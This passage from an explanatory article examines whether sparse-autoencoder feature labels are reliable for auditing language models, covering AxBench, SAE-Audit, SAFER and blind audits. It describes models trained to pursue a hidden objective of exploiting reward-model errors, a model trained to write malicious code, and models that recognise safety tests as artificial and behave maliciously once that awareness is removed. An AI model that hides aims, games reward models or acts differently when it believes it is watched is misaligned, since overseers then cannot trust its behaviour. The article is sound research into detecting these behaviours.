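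The comparison also requires the original model and the password, which the blue team did not have. The researchers did not steer or remove the suspicious features to test their effects, and they still disagree about whether SAEs would have helped. The labels describe the original Llama, and fine-tuning may have changed what some features respond to.

### How far the AxBench verdict depended on labels

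Wrong labels can affect conclusions about a whole method. AxBench (Wu et al., 2025) tests how well different methods make a model write about a given concept. Its best-known conclusion was that even simple baselines outperform SAEs. For SAEs, the benchmark uses the feature's label as the concept, so a wrong label lowers the score even if the feature has a strong and useful effect.

A language model rates each text 0, 1 or 2 for fluency (*F*), for following the instruction (*I*) and for including the concept (*C*). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

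$$\text{score}=\frac{3}{1/F+1/I+1/C}$$

The score is 0 if any of the ratings is 0. Suppose steering produces a fluent, relevant text about baseball. With the label "baseball", all the ratings are 2 and so is the score. If the same text is rated with the label "statistics in tables", the rating *C* is 0, so the score is 0.

*Steering LLMs?*, a reply from 2026, replaced the automatic labels with tags that people had given their own posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. For each feature, the researchers measured the share of a post's tokens on which the feature was active and checked how well that share predicted each tag. They scored the predictions with a version of F1 that doesn't depend on how common the tag is. They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with little direct effect on the output, then kept the 50 best matches for each site.

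With these features and labels, SAEs in Gemma-2-9B came close to the benchmark's result for LoRA, a method that trains a small set of extra weights. They still did worse than asking for the concept in the prompt. The researchers tuned their method on one layer and seven of the eleven sites, but it was also tested on another layer and the other four sites.

The labels explain only part of the improvement, because other things changed too. *Steering LLMs?* chose a separate steering strength for each feature, while AxBench used one strength for all features. The reply also used sparser SAEs, although a comparison suggested that this made little difference. The selected features steered better than random ones even with their original Neuronpedia labels, so choosing better features also helped, as it had for Arad and colleagues.

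Simpler labels may have made the task easier, since prompting also scored higher with them. But that can't be the whole explanation, because on the concept rating alone, steering was far behind prompting with Neuronpedia's labels and nearly level with it with the new ones. The rating model also made mistakes, sometimes giving 0 to texts that matched the label.

When the researchers tested 100 random features with their Neuronpedia labels, the results largely agreed with AxBench's. The original verdict therefore fairly describes steering with features chosen by their automatic labels, but it underestimates what SAE features can do after someone has checked the labels. The remedy needs tagged examples, which are plentiful for baseball but scarce for a model's own deception.

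### Names that fit random directions

*SAE-Audit* (Shen, 2026) used named features from an SAE for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to check another model's predictions about clinical trials. One language model named each feature, and another had to use the name to tell six passages that activated the feature from six that didn't. Of 11,082 named features, only 1,772 (16%) passed. More than half of these passed with two errors, the most the test allowed.

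Some names passed by luck. A name passed if the scorer made at most one error, or two errors of the same kind. Random guessing would achieve this in 43 of the 4,096 possible sets of answers, or about 1%. Each feature had two candidate names, and only the better one was kept, so roughly 2% of the 11,082 features, or about 230, would pass even if every name were meaningless.

For a stricter comparison, Shen trained separate simple predictors on SAE features, ordinary neurons and random directions. The language models then named the features each predictor had selected. Writing, choosing and testing the names each used a separate set of trial protocols. The standard test used the passages that activated the feature most, and the harder test added passages that activated it weakly. The table shows the share of names that passed.

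| Prediction task and test | SAE features | Neurons | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the trial finishes, standard | 46% | 25% | 20% |
| Whether the trial finishes, harder | 25% | 7% | 4% |
| Number of participants, standard | 38% | 18% | 16% |
| Number of participants, harder | 16% | 7% | 7% |

A fifth of the random directions got a name that passed the standard test for trial completion, so a pass is weak evidence that the model uses a direction for anything. SAE features were 2.3 times as likely as random directions to pass the standard test and six times as likely to pass the harder one, which includes weak activations, so a pass on the harder test is more informative.

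The comparison probably favours the SAE, because its features seem to have already passed the earlier naming test, while the neurons and random directions had not been filtered this way. Even so, fewer than half of the SAE features passed again. A label that has passed can also still be wrong. For example, one explanation of a prediction cites a feature named "listing specific cancer subtypes or anatomical sites", but the passage where the feature was most active reads "Limited legal capacity or legal incapacity".

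Shen also measured how wrong evidence affects the final conclusion. The system told the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash which named concepts a protocol contained and whether trials with those concepts had tended to finish, which raised the model's balanced accuracy from 61.0% to 71.2%. When Shen reversed every association, so that signs of an early end became signs of completion, accuracy fell about 18 points below its unaided level. The reversed evidence had no clear effect on GPT-5.6 Terra's accuracy. The experiment changed the associations but not the names, though a wrong name attached to a real association could mislead a trusting reader in much the same way.

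### Audits that found a known problem

The best-known success is a blind test by Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. They taught a language model about errors in *reward models*, which score a model's answers during training, and then trained it to exploit some of these errors. It also exploited errors they had described but never rewarded it for exploiting. This showed that it had learned a general aim, and gave the researchers a known answer to judge the audit against.

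Four teams then investigated the model without being told what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model and its training data identified the objective by finding the small part of the data that described the reward models' errors. Some of this work used SAE features that were highly active on those documents. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts, failed, so the problem wasn't obvious from ordinary conversation.

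A wrong label could do only limited harm here because the auditors used the labels just to find documents they could read. If a feature labelled "reward model bias" had responded to something else, the auditors would have seen this in the documents. In a real audit, though, the training data might contain no document that spells out the hidden aim. Other methods also led to the same answer in this audit, which makes the conclusion more credible but means the SAE wasn't always necessary. The model revealed secrets under strong questioning, and according to a summary by UNU, the United Nations University, searching the training data by meaning sometimes gave similar results to the SAE.

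Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a similar model and its training data in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, so other researchers can test a labelling method on a model whose hidden aim they already know.

Vocabulary labels have also had successes. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues applied the J-lens to two models trained to misbehave. The top words included "reward" and "bias" for the model trained to exploit reward models' errors, and "secretly" and "trick" for the model trained to write malicious code. These words fit what the researchers knew about each model's training, and they appeared even though the models didn't write them.

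This test was easier than the blind game because the researchers already knew which words would make sense. A word such as "trick" also doesn't show whether the model is tricking someone or has noticed a trick. Interventions can help settle such questions. In some safety tests, the J-lens produced "fake" and "fictional", which suggested that the model recognised the test as artificial. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for these words from the activations, the model sometimes behaved maliciously where it had behaved well before. The words therefore corresponded to something that affected the test result, and an auditor who ignored them might have trusted the good behaviour.

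Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, audited the data used to train reward models. Each item in the data has a preferred response and a rejected one. Instead of searching for safety-related words, they began with features whose activity differed between the two. If *h*ᵢ⁺ is feature *i*'s total activity on the preferred responses and *h*ᵢ⁻ its total on the rejected ones, its score is

$$s_i=\frac{h_i^+-h_i^-}{h_i^++h_i^-+C}$$

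where *C* is the average of *h*⁺ + *h*⁻ over all features. The constant keeps rare features from dominating. If *C* is 20, totals of 60 and 20 give a score of 0.40, while totals of 3 and 1 give only 0.08, although the ratio is the same.

GPT-4o then read the activating examples of the features with the largest scores and rated how relevant each feature was to safety. As a check, people also rated 500 random features. More than 80% of their ratings matched GPT-4o's, and none differed by more than two points on a five-point scale. People and GPT-4o read the same examples, so their agreement doesn't rule out errors that come from the examples.

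The stronger evidence came from retraining. Shi and colleagues used 32 top-rated features to find the preference pairs that did most to teach safety. Reversing the preferences in a small share of these pairs made new reward models much worse at judging safety but hardly affected how they judged ordinary chat. Removing the lowest-scoring pairs made the models better at judging safety. The features as a group must therefore have contained real information about safety, even if some individual labels were wrong.

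GPT-4o described the top-ranked feature as content that engages in or promotes harmful material, but the feature's score was +0.59, meaning it was more active on the preferred responses. This could be because safe responses often name the harm they refuse to help with. An auditor who read the label without checking the sign of the score would have taken the feature's activity as a sign of danger.

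### Checking a label before relying on it

An auditor can avoid some of the problems with word searches by starting from behaviour, as Shi and colleagues did. The auditor collects examples in which the model is known to lie and similar ones in which it is known to tell the truth, finds the features that differ between the two sets, and only then reads their labels. This can find a relevant feature whatever its label, but it also finds coincidences. If 65,536 features have no relation to lying and each has a 0.1% chance of appearing to differ, about 66 will do so, so it is essential to test the selected features on new examples.

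The differences may also come from the format of the examples. Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, looked for features that predict wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. They measured how much each feature depended on the letter of the correct answer, the wording of the prompt, the order of the options, and the topic and length of the text. They rejected a feature if it ranked in the top fifth on any of these measures. Of the features chosen by HalluSAE, an existing method, 95.5% failed. The rule is strict, since about 59% of features would fail by chance if the four measures were independent:

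$$1-0.8^4\approx 0.59$$

Still, 95.5% is a lot higher. An auditor looking for lies can make the same check by rewording the prompts and changing the topic while keeping the lie.

A label needs testing on text that wasn't used to write it. The test should include weak activations and near misses, because many random directions can pass a test that lacks them. It should also use the model under audit and the kind of text the audit involves, since a label may not hold for other text or after fine-tuning. High published scores can't replace this test, especially since the ranking of individual features can change with the sample of passages.

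If an auditor wants to draw a conclusion from a feature's *inactivity*, it must first have been active on known cases. If it is active on *n* out of *n* known lies, the lowest sensitivity that is still plausible at the usual 5% level is

$$s=0.05^{1/n}$$

The figure is 74% for ten lies and 90% for 30, and it applies only to lies of the kind tested. A feature that is active on every lie in a card game may be inactive when a model conceals a failed experiment.

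The most useful addition to a steering test is a control. Nourbakhsh and colleagues changed the selected features, then made the same changes to random features active on the same kind of text. In the question and the answer options, the selected features shifted the model's preferences more than the random ones did and corrected more wrong answers. But corrections were rare, and the same feature could push the model toward the right answer under one prompt format and the wrong one under another. A single successful example could therefore have led to the wrong conclusion about what a feature does.

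An auditor should also steer at several strengths in both directions and include a feature with an obvious effect, like the banana feature in the game experiments. If steering that feature works but suppressing "deception" changes nothing, the tool is probably working, and the problem could be the label, the SAE or the assumption that a single feature controls lying. If suppressing "deception" stops the lie but also makes the text incoherent, the result is hardly evidence for the label, because unrelated damage to the model might also have stopped the lie.
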